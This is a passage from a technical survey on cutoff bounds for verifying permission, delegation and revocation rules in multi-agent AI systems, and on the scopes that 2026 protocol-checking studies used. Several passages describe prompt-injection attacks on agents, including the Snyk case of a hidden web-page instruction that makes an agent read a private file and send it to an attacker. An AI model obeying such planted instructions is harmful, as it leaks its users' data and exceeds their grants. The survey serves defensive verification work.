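These applications rely on agreement protocols that Jaber and colleagues assume are correct. *Cutoff Bounds for Consensus Algorithms* (Marić, Sprenger and Basin, 2017) studies such protocols. A consensus algorithm lets several machines agree on one value even if some crash or messages get lost. A permission service might use one to keep copies of its revocation list identical. Marić and colleagues defined a language for writing these algorithms and a way to calculate a cutoff from the text of each one. For the algorithms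 they examined, the cutoff was five or seven machines, more than the three that were enough for nearly all the failures in Yuan and colleagues' study. The theorem covers crashes and lost messages but not machines that send false messages, so it would not apply if an attacker controlled one of the machines.

### Merging identities in security protocols

Research on security protocols has produced small bounds by a different method. In *Security Properties: Two Agents Are Sufficient* (2003), Comon-Lundh and Cortier proved that if there is an attack on a protocol with any number of agents, there is usually one with only two agents, one honest and one under the attacker's control.

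The proof works by renaming agents. If an attack involves 50 honest agents and 20 dishonest ones, we can give all the honest agents one name and all the dishonest ones another, then replay the messages. Agents can still accept every message they accepted before, provided that no rule requires two names to differ. If the attacker learned a secret in the original attack, the attacker learns the renamed secret in the replay.

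Permission systems often contain rules that break this argument. For example, a company may require that different people request and approve a payment. After the renaming, an honest requester and an honest approver have the same name, so the system rejects the approval. Comon-Lundh and Cortier can still bound the number of agents then, but the bound is higher than two. Their theorem also limits only the number of agents. The two agents may need to run the protocol many times, so checking one session for each would not be enough.

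Arapinis, Cortier and Kremer (2016) proved a similar result for electronic voting in *When Are Three Voters Enough for Privacy Properties?* If a protocol in the class they define has an attack on vote secrecy, it also has one with two honest voters and one dishonest voter. Two honest voters are necessary because secrecy here means that nobody can tell whether the two have swapped their votes. If people can vote again and only their last vote counts, the attack may also need up to ten ballots, or seven under further assumptions. The numbers of voters and ballots therefore need separate bounds, as do the numbers of agents and approval requests in a permission system.

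### How many steps are enough

A cutoff limits the number of agents to check, but not the length of their runs. For a system of fixed size, a completeness threshold limits run length by giving a number of steps beyond which no new violation can appear. If the property concerns individual states, the longest of the shortest routes to each reachable state is a safe threshold, because runs up to that length reach every such state.

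The running example, with two agents, one permission and single-deletion revocation, starts in one state. The next four steps add two, three, six and four new states, in that order. That accounts for all 16, so four steps are enough. TLC detects this automatically, because it stops when its queue of unexamined states is empty. An Alloy check with a fixed trace length doesn't detect it, so the engineer has to know the threshold or choose a generous limit.

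Under the path rule, the number of steps needed to reach every reachable state can be calculated exactly for any number of agents. The person can make *n* grants and the agents can make *n*(*n* − 1) among themselves, which gives *n*² possible grants for one permission. Each step adds at most one grant, so reaching the state that contains all of them takes *n*² steps. No reachable state takes longer, since its grants can always be added in order, starting with those from the person. With three agents, nine steps are enough, so a twelve-step check covers every state of this model. Five agents need 25 steps, so a twelve-step check misses some states. Adding agents without adding steps therefore extends the check to larger systems but can leave some of their states unchecked.

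With two permissions, the figure for three agents doubles to 18. Here the engineer can avoid the extra steps by checking one permission at a time, because granting "read" never affects who holds "send". This would not work if granting one permission depended on the other.

Thresholds can be very large. A system with *s* yes-or-no entries has up to 2^*s* states, and if it goes through all of them one at a time, like a counter, the last one takes 2^*s* − 1 steps to reach. A solver can look for a limit by checking whether any run of a given length avoids repeating a state. If none does, longer runs reach no new states. The limit found this way is often higher than necessary. With two agents under the path rule, every state can be reached within four steps, but a run can go at least nine steps without repeating one.

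Some step limits hold for any number of processes. Esparza describes one, due to Rackoff, for nameless processes that communicate through a shared store with a lock. If some number of them can reach an unsafe state, they can do so within a number of steps that is doubly exponential in the size of one process's program. The limit is finite, but 2^(2^*n*) already exceeds four billion when *n* is five.

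### Rules that survive deletion

Some properties of static designs have small bounds because of the logical form of the rules. Suppose an organization has three rules about its agents:

- An agent may delegate only to an agent that ranks below it.
- If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, then A ranks above C.
- No agent ranks above itself.

An engineer wants to confirm that two agents can never delegate to each other. A counterexample would contain two agents that do, perhaps along with thousands of others. If all the others were deleted, the two would still delegate to each other, and they would still obey the rules because each rule applies to every agent or every combination of agents. A check with two agents therefore settles the question for every size.

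Logicians call the corresponding class of formulas the Bernays–Schönfinkel class. A formula in this class states that certain elements exist and then what is true of all elements, without using functions. If any structure satisfies the formula, so does a structure with no more elements than the formula names, or with a single element if it names none.

Adding the rule "every agent has an agent that ranks above it" invalidates the argument, because deleting agents may remove somebody's superior. The rules then require an endless sequence of superiors above any agent, with none appearing twice. No finite organization satisfies them, so a larger bound would not help, and Alloy would report no counterexample to any claim at any scope. Asking the analyzer for one valid organization, as Jackson recommends, would expose the problem.

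Momtahan looked for similar bounds for Alloy, whose full language is undecidable, and proposed a theorem that gives a threshold scope for some of the types in some formulas. It applies in particular to data-independent systems. A system is data-independent in a type if its behavior does not depend on which values of that type it handles. Permissions in the running example seem to qualify, since the rules are the same for "read" and "send". Agents are harder to treat this way because the property depends on how grants connect them. An engineer might therefore have a proven bound for permissions but still need another argument for agents.

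### Proving a cutoff for one design

A design that fits none of the known classes may still have a provable cutoff. *Proving Cutoff Bounds for Safety Properties in First-Order Logic* (Lotan, Frenkel and Shoham, 2024) presents a proof method based on removing one component at a time. The engineer specifies which component to delete and how the states of the smaller system correspond to those of the larger one. A solver then checks whether the smaller system can match every step of the larger one. If so, any violation in a system above the cutoff size has a corresponding violation in a system with one component fewer, and repeating the deletion leads to a violation at the cutoff size.

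One of their examples resembles a tree of agents in which each agent reports that it has finished only after all its sub-agents have reported. The property to check is that when the top agent has finished, every agent has. Suppose that in some run of a large tree, the top agent has finished but some agent X has not. Deleting any other agent, Y, and attaching Y's sub-agents to the agent above Y gives a smaller tree that still follows the rule, because the agent above Y waited for Y, and Y waited for its sub-agents. The top agent has still finished and X still has not. Repeating the deletion leaves only the top agent and X, and checking that two-agent tree shows that the violation is impossible, so the cutoff is two.

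The argument depends on the tree being finite, which first-order logic cannot express. A solver working directly on the rules can return an infinite tree in which the top agent has infinitely many agents below it but none directly below. The top agent then has no agents to wait for, so it finishes immediately. Reducing the size step by step avoids this false alarm because the reduction only has to work for finite systems.

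With Lotan and colleagues' method, the engineer has to supply an idea about each design. *Tractable Verification of Model Transformations* (Lúcio, 2026) instead proves a cutoff for a whole restricted language, so a program can calculate the cutoff. A model transformation is a program that translates one structured description into another, such as a diagram of software classes into an outline of Java code. The properties have the form "for every pattern of this type in the input, there is a matching pattern in the output".

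One of Lúcio's bounds on the size of the smallest faulty input is *p*(1 + (*m* − 1)*rd*)(*a* + 1). Here *p* is the number of elements in the larger of the property's two patterns, *m* the largest number of elements one rule matches, *r* the number of relevant rules, *d* the depth to which rules depend on the results of earlier ones, and *a* the number of further elements each element requires. The proof starts with the input pattern that has no match in the output. This pattern has at most *p* elements. At each of *d* levels, each of *r* rules can add up to *m* − 1 new elements, and every element adds those it requires. With *p* = 2, *m* = 2, *r* = 3, *d* = 2 and *a* = 1, the bound is 28.

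The rest of the input can be deleted, because rules in this language only add to the output. Deleting input elements therefore cannot create the missing match. This reasoning also shows that the formula gives a larger bound than necessary. Lúcio reduces the bound by working out how many elements of each type a fault can involve, in one case from 735 to six. Across 29 transformations and 899 properties, the tool proved 552 properties and found counterexamples to 345, some of them deliberate tests. It could not decide the other two within the time limit.

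Lúcio lists the features that would invalidate the proof: rules that require something to be absent, rules that delete, matches that follow chains of any length, and properties that forbid something instead of requiring it. The running example has the last three. Revocation deletes grants, an agent's authority depends on a chain of any length, and the property forbids access without such a chain. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether three agents are enough to check revocation.

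Lúcio's theorem could also apply to a neighboring part of the system, the translation of a permission policy into settings for the gateway that enforces it. Many organizations would need this step because they would write the policy in a different format. The theorem covers properties such as "every restriction in the policy has a corresponding setting in the gateway". If the translation also stays within the restricted language, a check up to the calculated bound would establish the property for policies of any length.

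## Delegation chains: how many agents and how many links must be checked

The published cutoffs do not cover delegation in general, but some delegation rules need only a very small check. Others need a scope with two organizations, two people or two revocations at once, which adding more agents does not provide.

### Proving attenuation one link at a time

Attenuation is the easiest rule to verify for systems of every size. Suppose each grant is a token that lists permissions and names its parent, the token it came from. A service signs a new token only if the parent has every permission on the new one. Attenuation holds if no token ever has a permission that its parent lacks.

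The proof is by induction. The property holds at the start, when there are no tokens, and if it holds in any state, it still holds after one more permitted step, so it holds after any number of steps. To check the second part, the tool starts from every state that satisfies the property, including states the system can't reach, and examines what a single step can do.

A check with two tokens, one permission and one step is enough to show whether the service can issue a token with a permission that its parent lacks, regardless of the number of agents and links. Suppose the service issued such a token in a state with thousands of tokens. Because it looks only at the parent, it would still issue the token if every token but the parent were deleted. If the check finds no such case, each agent in a chain has at most the permissions of the previous one, so the hundredth has at most what the person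 first granted.

A search from the initial state to depth five covers only chains of up to five links, so it does not prove that a receiver in a longer chain never gets more authority than the giver had. Suppose a token has room for five restrictions, such as "only to this client", and each link adds one. The sixth grant then removes the oldest restriction and gives its receiver more authority than the giver had. A one-step check also starts from states where all five places are full, so it finds this fault if its scope allows six restrictions.

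Induction removes the limit on the number of steps, but the size of each state is still bounded. For the revocation routine that stops after five levels, a one-step check would find the fault without first building the chain, but the state would still need to include seven agents.

A one-step check can also raise false alarms, because it may start from states the system can never reach. For example, a system with cascading revocation might refuse any grant that would close a loop. The running example's property holds in a state where the person has granted "send" to A, and A and B have granted it to each other. If the person then revokes the grant to A, both agents keep access without a chain to the person. But the system would have refused B's grant to A, so it can never reach that starting state. The engineer can add "there are no loops" to the property and check that every step preserves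 the combined statement.

A developer used this technique in *Alloy caught what we missed!*, a thread on a software design forum. The design required a signed attestation for every grant and revocation of a permission. Alloy showed that one attestation could support both a grant and a revocation, and a retry could also have attached the same attestation to two grants. After repairing the rules, the developer let traces begin in any valid state and checked that the rules still held after one or two steps. The developer concluded that this covers traces of every length, which is correct only for as many grants and attestations as the scope allows.

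### Agents with more than one grantor

In the running example, the person might give "read" to A and "send" to B, so that no agent can both open the records and email them. If A then passes "read" to B, B can do both. Every grant obeys attenuation, since the person had both permissions and A had "read".

This violation requires two agents, two permissions and three steps. A model that allows each agent only one grantor cannot reach it, however long the chains are. Checking one permission at a time would also miss it, because the property involves two permissions together. That shortcut does work for checking who can use "send". If the harm requires three permissions and the person gives each one to a different agent, the smallest example has three agents and five grants. The scope therefore needs at least as many permissions as the largest combination that the property forbids.

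B doesn't need both permissions. A could read the records and paste them into a message to B, and B could then send them. Zhou and Zhang treat access to a document and authority to transmit it as separate decisions for this reason. A model that records only who holds which permission can't represent this leak, so the engineer also has to include in the model the information that agents pass to each other.

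Agents with several grantors seem to be common. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 applications built with LangGraph, a framework for combining agents. In 31 of the graphs, at least one component had more than one predecessor. These graphs show which component can run after which, not who granted authority to whom, so they are indirect evidence. The researchers also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input and recorded which agents called which. In 13 of these combinations, at least one agent had more than one caller.

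Revocation is harder to define when an agent has several grantors. Liu and colleagues' rule removes authority only from agents that a trusted root can no longer reach. They compared it with simpler rules on 1,960 revocations from their recorded runs. One simpler rule, which revokes the receiver and everything below it, gave the right answer in 35.7 percent of cases. In 320 cases a shared agent had another grantor, and this simpler rule wrongly cut off the agent every time.

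A rule that followed the chain only within one organization was right in 49.0 percent of cases. It missed agents in all 880 cases where the revocation should have reached another organization. A model with only one organization cannot show this failure, however many agents it has, but two agents in different organizations are enough. For example, a person grants "send" to A, A grants it to B in another organization, and the person then revokes the grant to A.

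Simultaneous revocations create another fault. Suppose the person grants "send" to A and to C, and A also grants it to C. Revoking either of C's grants alone should leave C with access. If an administrator revokes both at once but the system calculates each effect separately, neither revocation appears to remove C's access, so the system leaves C authorized. Liu and colleagues sampled 39,991 sets of two to four grants in randomly generated graphs. In about 21 percent of cases, combining the separate results missed at least one agent who should have lost access.

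This fault can occur with only two agents, but the model must allow one step to revoke two grants. If every step revokes a single grant and updates the record before the next step, checking will miss the fault at any scope. Zhou and Zhang point out a similar condition on *Bounded Agents*, the proposal for session ceilings. Its guarantee about combined actions assumes that the system admits actions one at a time.

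### Grants that support each other

The loop that defeats cascading revocation, in which A and B authorize each other, is a problem that database designers dealt with in the 1970s. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes a system that lets users pass on privileges over tables and gives every grant a timestamp. After a revocation, the grants a user has made survive only if they are later than the earliest grant that the user still has.

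Suppose the person grants "send" to A at time 1, A grants it to B at time 2, and B grants it back to A at time 3. When the person revokes the first grant, the only grant A still holds dates from time 3. A's grant to B is older than that, so the system deletes it. B now holds no grant, so the system also deletes B's grant to A.

The rule works for loops of any length. Every surviving grant comes either from the person or from someone who received a surviving grant earlier. Tracing a grant back therefore always leads to an earlier one, so the path can't go around a loop. Since the number of grants is finite, the path must end at the person.

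The original mechanism still had a fault. It recorded at most one grant of each type from one user to another, so it had room for only one timestamp. Fagin (1978), in *On an Authorization Mechanism*, showed by example that it could deny users a privilege they should have. A case in the running example, supposing that the record keeps the first timestamp, would be:

1. The person grants "send" to A.
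2. A grants it to C.
3. The person grants it to B.
4. B grants it to A.
5. A grants it to C again.
6. The person revokes the grant to A.

A's remaining grant, from B, dates from step 4, but the system recorded A's grant to C at step 2, so it deletes the grant to C. C should keep access, because A repeated that grant at step 5, when it already had authority from B. Fagin fixed this by storing repeated grants separately, and he proved that the modified mechanism is correct.

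This example takes three agents and six steps. The running example's property wouldn't detect it at any size, because C loses access instead of keeping it. The engineer also needs a property about which agents must keep their access, and has to decide which agents those are. Without step 5, for example, the path rule would let C keep "send" through the chain from the person to B, A and C, but the timestamp rule would remove it because A had nothing from B when it granted it to C.

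Some systems try to prevent loops instead. If a system only stops agents from granting a permission back to their own grantor, three agents can still form a ring in which A grants to B, B to C, and C to A. The smallest failure then takes three agents and five steps. If the system detects rings of up to ten agents, the smallest failure takes eleven agents.

Liu and colleagues found cycles in 29 of their 47 workflow graphs, so a rule against loops could interfere with ordinary work. They instead record each retry or repeated call as a new event, which keeps the record free of cycles even when the program has them. The scope of a check must then also limit the number of repetitions.

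### What access-control theory proves

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models how permissions spread. The model is a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object it might access. Each cell lists the rights that the subject has to the object. A command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether a right can ever reach a cell that did not already contain it.

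They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every such system. Their proof, like the one Esparza sketches, uses a row of components to simulate a Turing machine, but here the row can grow. When the machine's head moves past the last cell, a command creates another subject, and the previous subject "owns" it. An agent that creates a sub-agent, which then creates its own, could produce the same kind of chain.

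Therefore, no formula can give a sufficient number of agents and steps for every set of rules in the model, although a single design, such as the path rule, may have a proof. *The Typed Access Matrix Model* (Sandhu, 1992) added that most policies of practical interest fall into the undecidable cases, even if every deletion of a right is reversible.

For systems in which each command performs only one operation, Harrison and colleagues concluded that the shortest sequence leading to a leak has at most *g*(*s* + 1)(*o* + 1) + 1 steps, where *g* is the number of kinds of right, *s* the number of subjects and *o* the number of objects, including subjects. The bound holds because a command that creates a subject can't also give it rights, so all new subjects start out identical and one can stand in for the rest. Commands also can't test for the absence of a right, so deletions never make another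 command possible.

*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, corrects an error in this proof. Under the 1976 definition, a right also leaks if a subject has it, loses it and gets it back, so a deletion can matter. The corrected bound is larger. For two rights, four subjects and one file, it rises from 61 steps to as many as 104.

Few agent systems would meet the one-operation condition. An orchestrating agent usually creates a sub-agent and gives it permissions in the same step, and even recording which agent created it takes a second operation. If the system can't create anything, the question becomes decidable, but Harrison and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-complete, among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. The running time probably grows exponentially in the worst case.

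#### Roles that administrators assign

Role-based systems have a more useful bound. A role such as "reader" carries a set of permissions, and members of administrative roles can assign roles to users or take them away. A rule may require the user to have some roles and lack others. *Policy Analysis for Self-administrated Role-Based Access Control* (Ferrara, Madhusudan and Parlato, 2013) proved that if any user can obtain a forbidden role, it can happen with at most *k* + 1 users changing roles, where *k* is the number of administrative roles.

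Suppose user T obtains the forbidden role with the help of thousands of others. A helper is essential at a step if the step needs an administrator and the helper is the only member of the required role. The proof shortens the sequence as follows:

1. Remove all role changes of any helper who is never essential. Another administrator can always carry out the steps.
2. For each remaining helper, find the last step at which the helper is essential and remove the helper's later role changes.

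Two remaining helpers can't both be essential for the same administrative role at their last such steps, because the earlier helper would still be in that role and the later one wouldn't be its only member. So there are at most *k* helpers, plus T. If membership of the administrative roles never changes, tracking one user is enough. Ferrara and colleagues also simplified realistic policies with thousands of users and often had to track only three or four.

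The theorem would cover many agent systems in which a manager agent assigns roles to others. An engineer can also use it to detect merged permissions, such as one agent holding both "read" and "send". The engineer adds a test role that an administrator can give only to an agent with both, then checks whether any agent can obtain that role. If the administrative roles are "owner", "reader" and "sender", checking with four agents is enough.

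It doesn't cover cascading revocation, because in this model an agent keeps its role even if the administrator who assigned it is later removed. It also doesn't put a small limit on the number of steps, since four agents and ten roles allow 2^40 combinations of role assignments, or about a trillion. *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* (Jha, Li and colleagues) showed that analyzing such policies is PSPACE-complete in general.

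Mohawk, a tool for finding errors in role policies, uses relationships between the roles and the rules to calculate a completeness threshold, in steps, that is lower than the worst case. Ranise, Truong and Traverso used a different technique, parameterized model checking, to analyze access policies for any number of users.

#### Policies that span organizations

In trust management, each organization defines its own roles and can refer to those of others, as in "my readers are my partners' auditors". Li, Mitchell and Winsborough (2005), in *Beyond Proof-of-Compliance*, studied whether one role will always contain only members of another, whatever statements other parties add or remove. For the main language they considered, a counterexample may need principals that the policy doesn't mention, but the number needed has a bound that grows exponentially with the policy's size. This result could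 apply to agents from several companies whose access depends on membership of each other's groups. The bound is often too large to use directly, but it shows that a finite check can settle the question.

Margrave, an analyzer for access policies and firewalls, instead uses the logical form of each question. For some forms, including the Bernays–Schönfinkel class, it can calculate a bound on how many elements must be checked to find a counterexample if one exists. This suits questions about a fixed agent policy, such as whether a contractor's agent can ever approve a payment. There may be no such bound for questions about delegation chains of unlimited length.

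### A state count is not a scope

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a system for delegation between AI agents in US federal agencies. A trusted service that contains no large language model signs every token. Patil used TLC to check six properties, including attenuation, tracing each action to the person who authorized it, and limiting agents to a list of permitted calls. TLC found no violations in two configurations, which had 368,509 and 2,744,789 states.

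The paper does not give the number of agents, links or permissions in either configuration, and nobody can work them out from the state counts. Suppose a person starts with *p* permissions and each of *L* links passes on some or all of what it received. Each permission travels along anywhere from zero to *L* links, so there are (*L* + 1)^*p* possible chains. Very different scopes give similar totals:

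| Links | Permissions | Possible chains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 2,097,152 |
| 4 | 9 | 1,953,125 |
| 11 | 6 | 2,985,984 |
| 139 | 3 | 2,744,000 |

A fault that needs five links could appear only in the last two rows, and one that needs four permissions only in the first three. *SentinelAgent*'s model also includes permitted calls, output types, links between tokens and revocations, so its chains were probably short. If each link had seven independent yes-or-no entries, three links would produce about two million states.

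The larger configuration has about 7.4 times as many states as the smaller one. Adding just one permission to a six-link chain in the simple chain model has a similar effect, multiplying the total by seven.

The number of states checked hardly matters for attenuation. Patil describes the properties as "enforced by construction", provided that the service works correctly, because the service checks them before it signs a token or allows a call. This is essentially the induction argument, which covers chains of every length. The TLC run adds some evidence that no other step in the model, such as revocation, breaks attenuation.

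The design also avoids loops, because each token has one parent and the tokens form a tree. Revoking a token revokes everything below it. Tests of the prototype included a chain of depth 32, and the service reconstructed another of depth 33 in 0.03 milliseconds. Such tests can reveal a depth limit in the code, but they cover only the chains the tester chose.

However, one agent can receive two tokens. Patil argues that two chains that share no data, or only read the data they share, keep all their properties when they run together, because each property concerns one chain's own tokens. For the same reason, none of the properties rules out an agent that gets "read" from one chain and "send" from another. Adding agents or links to the model would not expose this problem; checking for it requires a property that covers all of an agent's tokens together. Patil leaves open the problems of collusion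 through hidden channels and influence between chains without formal delegation.

### Matching the scope to the kind of delegation

Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, distinguish six kinds of delegation for AI agents. Their definitions imply different demands on a bounded check:

| Kind of delegation | What the scope must include | Smallest check for a basic fault |
|---|---|---|
| Full, without constraints | Agents | Two agents, one step from any valid state |
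| Scoped, for some actions or resources | Permissions and nested resources | As many permissions as the property combines, and a folder inside another |
| Conditional, while something is true | Changes in the condition | One agent, with the condition true at the grant and false at the use |
| Depth-bounded, with at most *K* onward links | Links | *K* + 2 agents |
| Temporal, between set times | Times | One agent, one expiry time and a use after it |
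| Group, if *n* of *m* people agree | People and approvals | *m* people and *n* − 1 approvals |

Group delegation can be handled outside the model. Ibrahim and Li suggest a trusted component could count the approvals before the system records the delegation. A check that starts from the recorded delegations then relies on that count being correct.

Their design works out access when an agent asks for it. To view a folder, the agent needs an active session in the folder's part of the organization and a chain of delegations from a person who is allowed to view the folder. This has the same effect as the path rule, so two agents that delegate to each other lose access once the person's delegation is gone.

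In the core design, a session records which agent is acting but not whom it is acting for. Suppose Bob may view the folder, Alice may not, and both delegate to the same agent. While the agent works for Alice in a session that covers the folder, it also has a valid chain from Bob. It therefore meets both requirements for access and can open the folder for Alice, unless an extra condition ties the session to one person's delegation. The fault needs one agent and two people, so checking a model with only one person would not find it, however many agents the model had.

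Faults can also arise when overlapping grants have different expiry times. Suppose A has "send" until evening and grants it to B until noon. The person also grants it to B until evening, and B grants it to C until evening. The person then revokes the direct grant to B. B still has authority from A, so cascading revocation leaves C's grant in place. After noon, B has no authority left, but C can still send email if the system checks only the expiry time on C's own grant. Even the path rule would allow this if the system applied it only when someone revoked a grant. The fault requires three agents, five steps and two expiry times. A check would miss it if it used only one expiry time, or if it covered only a single chain, even with many expiry times.

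## Multi-agent protocols: the sizes checked so far and the sizes deployed

Researchers who checked agent protocols in 2026 typically modeled between one and seven agents. In November of that year, an experiment at Anthropic ran a thousand agents as one team. Whether this difference in size matters depends on the protocol and the property being checked.

### Two protocols and the questions they leave open

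The Model Context Protocol connects the program that runs an agent to servers that offer tools, data or ready-made prompts. In the running example, agent A could use one server to read the folder of records and another to send the email.

In the Agent2Agent protocol, each agent publishes a card that lists its skills and security arrangements. Another agent can then give it a task and follow that task until it succeeds, fails or is canceled. For example, agent A could have agent B check the figures.

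Both protocols leave important questions about authority to whoever builds the system. The Model Context Protocol recommends asking for the user's consent and keeping a log, but doesn't require either, so whether A needs the person's approval before it sends the email depends on the software that runs A. Agent2Agent has no rule of attenuation, so B doesn't violate the protocol if it passes on more authority than it received. It also doesn't require consent, logging or the revocation of credentials.

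Malicious text in the folder could persuade A to give B permission to send email. A would receive the text through one protocol and grant the permission through the other. Zheng and colleagues found that no protocol they studied makes anyone responsible for preventing this.

### From specification text to tests of real software

Their system, AgentThread, looks for such gaps in five protocols: the two above, the Agent Network Protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Client Protocol, which connects coding agents to text editors. It works as follows:

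1. People collect each protocol's specification, documentation and reference software.
2. A partly automated step extracts every clause that affects behavior and labels it as a requirement, a recommendation, an option or a gap. If a clause has two possible readings, the model will allow both.
3. Another partly automated step turns the clauses into structured records of who may act, under what conditions, and what changes as a result.
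4. A compiler translates the records into a TLA+ model. The model's steps include actions that the protocol permits, events such as a token expiring, and an attacker's moves.
5. TLC checks each property in a separate run, because it would otherwise stop at the first violation.
6. Where possible, hand-written adapters replay each counterexample on the protocol's actual software.

The attacker can plant instructions in web pages and tool outputs, exaggerate what a tool or agent can do, and pass on more authority than it received. In the Agent2Agent model, which has four agents and three capabilities, TLC found a trace in which one agent delegates a capability and the attacker then delegates it again, beyond the original grant. Zheng and colleagues call this a design gap because the specification doesn't forbid it.

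They applied 11 security checks to each of the five protocols, for 55 combinations. Ten did not apply, ten passed and 35 failed. Tests on real software confirmed 12 of the failures, and the other 23 concern only the specification. TLC found only 24 violations across the five models, so some of the 35 failures seem to rest on a requirement missing from the text rather than on a trace that leads to a bad state.

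The researchers ran 80 tests on real software: 64 on the protocols' software kits, nine on combinations of protocols and seven on reference servers. Some tests carried out an attack, while others only confirmed that the software has no function or data field that could enforce the rule. For the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, the researchers reproduced nine of ten findings. In the tenth, the web connection underneath the protocol made up for the missing safeguard. A replay is limited evidence of conformance because it shows that the software and the model agree on only one trace. *AgentRFC*, an earlier version of the project, describes the protocols in more detail and reports 33 violations in single protocols, 20 violations in combinations and 42 software tests.

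To combine two protocols, Zheng and colleagues joined their models with a bridge, meaning the software that carries information from one protocol to the other. They then checked 43 security obligations across eight combinations and found violations of 30:

| Combination | Limits | Obligations | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent | 3 agents, 2 sessions, 3 capabilities, 8 messages | 9 | 7 |
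| Two Model Context Protocol servers in a chain | 8 messages | 7 | 5 |
| Model Context Protocol and Agent Communication Protocol | 6 messages | 4 | 3 |
| Agent2Agent and Agent Communication Protocol | 3 agents, 3 capabilities, 6 messages | 5 | 3 |
| Two Agent2Agent networks | 3 agents, 3 capabilities, 6 messages | 4 | 2 |
| Model Context Protocol and Agent Client Protocol | 10 operations | 6 | 4 |
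| Agent Network Protocol and Model Context Protocol | 8 operations | 4 | 3 |
| Agent Network Protocol and Agent2Agent | 8 operations | 4 | 3 |

No run in any model was longer than twelve operations. In one violation, a tool returns text with a hidden instruction, and the bridge carries the text to an agent that coordinates others. That agent then delegates more authority than the recipient's grant allows. Neither protocol's log covers the bridge, so neither contains the whole sequence.

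The nine software tests of combinations covered only the chained servers and the pairing with the Agent Client Protocol. The results for the other six combinations come only from models.

### Violations, passes and combinations of three

Zheng and colleagues defend their small limits by arguing that larger ones are "not needed to witness these findings", which is true for the violations. Their motivating case, previously reported by the security company Snyk, needs one agent and two servers. The agent fetches a web page through the first server, and an instruction hidden in the page makes it read a private file through the second. The agent then sends the file's contents to the attacker through the first server.

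The defense doesn't cover the checks that passed, which were 11 of the 35 properties TLC checked in single protocols and 13 of the 43 obligations in combinations. Zheng and colleagues add that larger limits only introduce "symmetric interleavings", or orders of steps that differ in which agent does what. That is true when an extra agent duplicates another, but not when it makes a delegation chain longer, because renaming the agents in a three-agent chain can't produce a four-agent chain.

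The limit on operations also restricts the search. With four agents and three capabilities, there are 36 possible delegations of one capability from one agent to another. If each operation adds one, a run of twelve operations can include at most a third of them. The researchers chose limits that fit the attacks they had in mind, so a pass is little evidence against attacks that exceed those limits. A cutoff theorem would show that checking up to some limit is enough, but delegation between named agents generally doesn't meet the conditions for one.

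For single protocols, this weakness has little practical effect. Of the ten combinations of protocol and check that passed, four concern message format, three opening and closing sessions, two verifying identity, and one proving that an agent has the capabilities it claims. Checking these mostly requires looking at only one message, session or agent, so the number of agents should rarely matter. No protocol passed a check on delegation, consent, logging or revocation, so there are no passing results in those areas to extend to larger systems.

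The 13 passes in combinations are harder to interpret. Six come from models with three agents, and some of the obligations concern delegation. For example, two joined Agent2Agent networks satisfied two of their four obligations, but three joined networks might not satisfy the same two.

Zheng and colleagues left out combinations of three protocols because these would multiply the number of states and make it harder to tell which bridge caused a failure. Those are good reasons to start with pairs, but some faults appear only when three protocols are combined. Suppose every bridge labels a request with the protocol it has just left, and the email tool refuses requests that come from the web. The label is correct when a request crosses one bridge, but if it crosses a second, that bridge replaces "web" with the name of the middle protocol, and the tool accepts the request. Checks of pairs would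 miss this fault, however many agents they included.

### Checks with one to seven agents

In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write coordination protocols for 48 tasks with three to seven agents each. TLC checked the protocols, and the language model used the counterexamples to repair faults. The properties checked concern coordination more than permission. For example, two agents may never hold the same lock at the same time, and the agents may never all be stuck waiting for each other. Thirty protocols passed at the first attempt, and the other 18 passed after at most four repairs. The final models had between 30 states and 7.7 million, and TLC checked each in under a minute.

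These results need less extrapolation than most. A protocol written for seven named agents runs with the same seven, so the checked size is the deployed size. The limit on message queues, three waiting messages by default, also restricts the results less than it might seem, because TLC reports a violation if a queue exceeds it. A clean result therefore proves that no queue in the model ever does.

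Xia and colleagues still warn that their guarantee is incomplete outside the limits they chose. Behavior missing from the model is a more serious problem. Five of the 29 repairs dealt with checks that had run out of time, either by lowering a queue limit or by simplifying how agents retry failed work in the model. The running system kept the original retries.

*Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) checked a protocol that keeps several agents' copies of a shared document up to date. An agent must get exclusive access before it writes, and other agents' copies then become invalid. With three agents and one document, TLC covered about 2,400 states and reported no violation. Parakhin considered three agents enough to expose the relevant problems and expected the properties to hold with ten, but wrote of the ten-agent case, "I have not verified it and will not claim it".

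One of the properties, that two agents never both have a modified copy, follows from the rules of the published model without a search. A copy becomes modified only when its agent writes, and the same step makes every other copy invalid. The property therefore holds for any number of agents.

Another property, which limits how long an agent can use an outdated copy, fails with a single agent. It requires the agent's read count minus the version it last fetched to be at most three. The read count starts at zero, the version starts at one, and no step resets the count, so after five reads the difference is four. TLC should have found this violation, so the report of no violations must come from a different version of the model or from an unstated cap on reads. Comparing the model with the reported result is more useful here than adding agents.

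*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) explicitly relies on the small scope hypothesis. The proposed system blocks forbidden actions while the language model is still generating them, and it distributes policy updates across a network. The TLA+ model has one agent, three possible actions and a maximum policy version of five. TLC found 324 states and no violation.

Sharma illustrates the need for the system with 5,000 copies of a medical agent. Checking one copy would be enough if all of them always had the same policy and never affected each other. But policies travel across a network, and two officials may issue conflicting updates at the same time. Agents that receive the updates in different orders could then enforce different rules. Sharma acknowledges that the model leaves out simultaneous agents and conflicting updates. The small scope hypothesis doesn't address this omission,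 because a model with one agent excludes any fault that requires two agents.

In *µACP*, Mallick and Chebolu (2026) checked a protocol for agents on devices with little memory and power. Their models had three to seven agents and allowed messages to get lost or arrive twice. TLC found no violation of three properties: agents never overspend their resources, messages are well formed, and messages to working agents eventually arrive. Mallick and Chebolu also proved the resource property by induction, so that result doesn't depend on the size of the models checked.

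The published limits and reasons compare as follows. A dash means that the publication gives no figure.

| Check | Agents | Steps | States | Stated reason for the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
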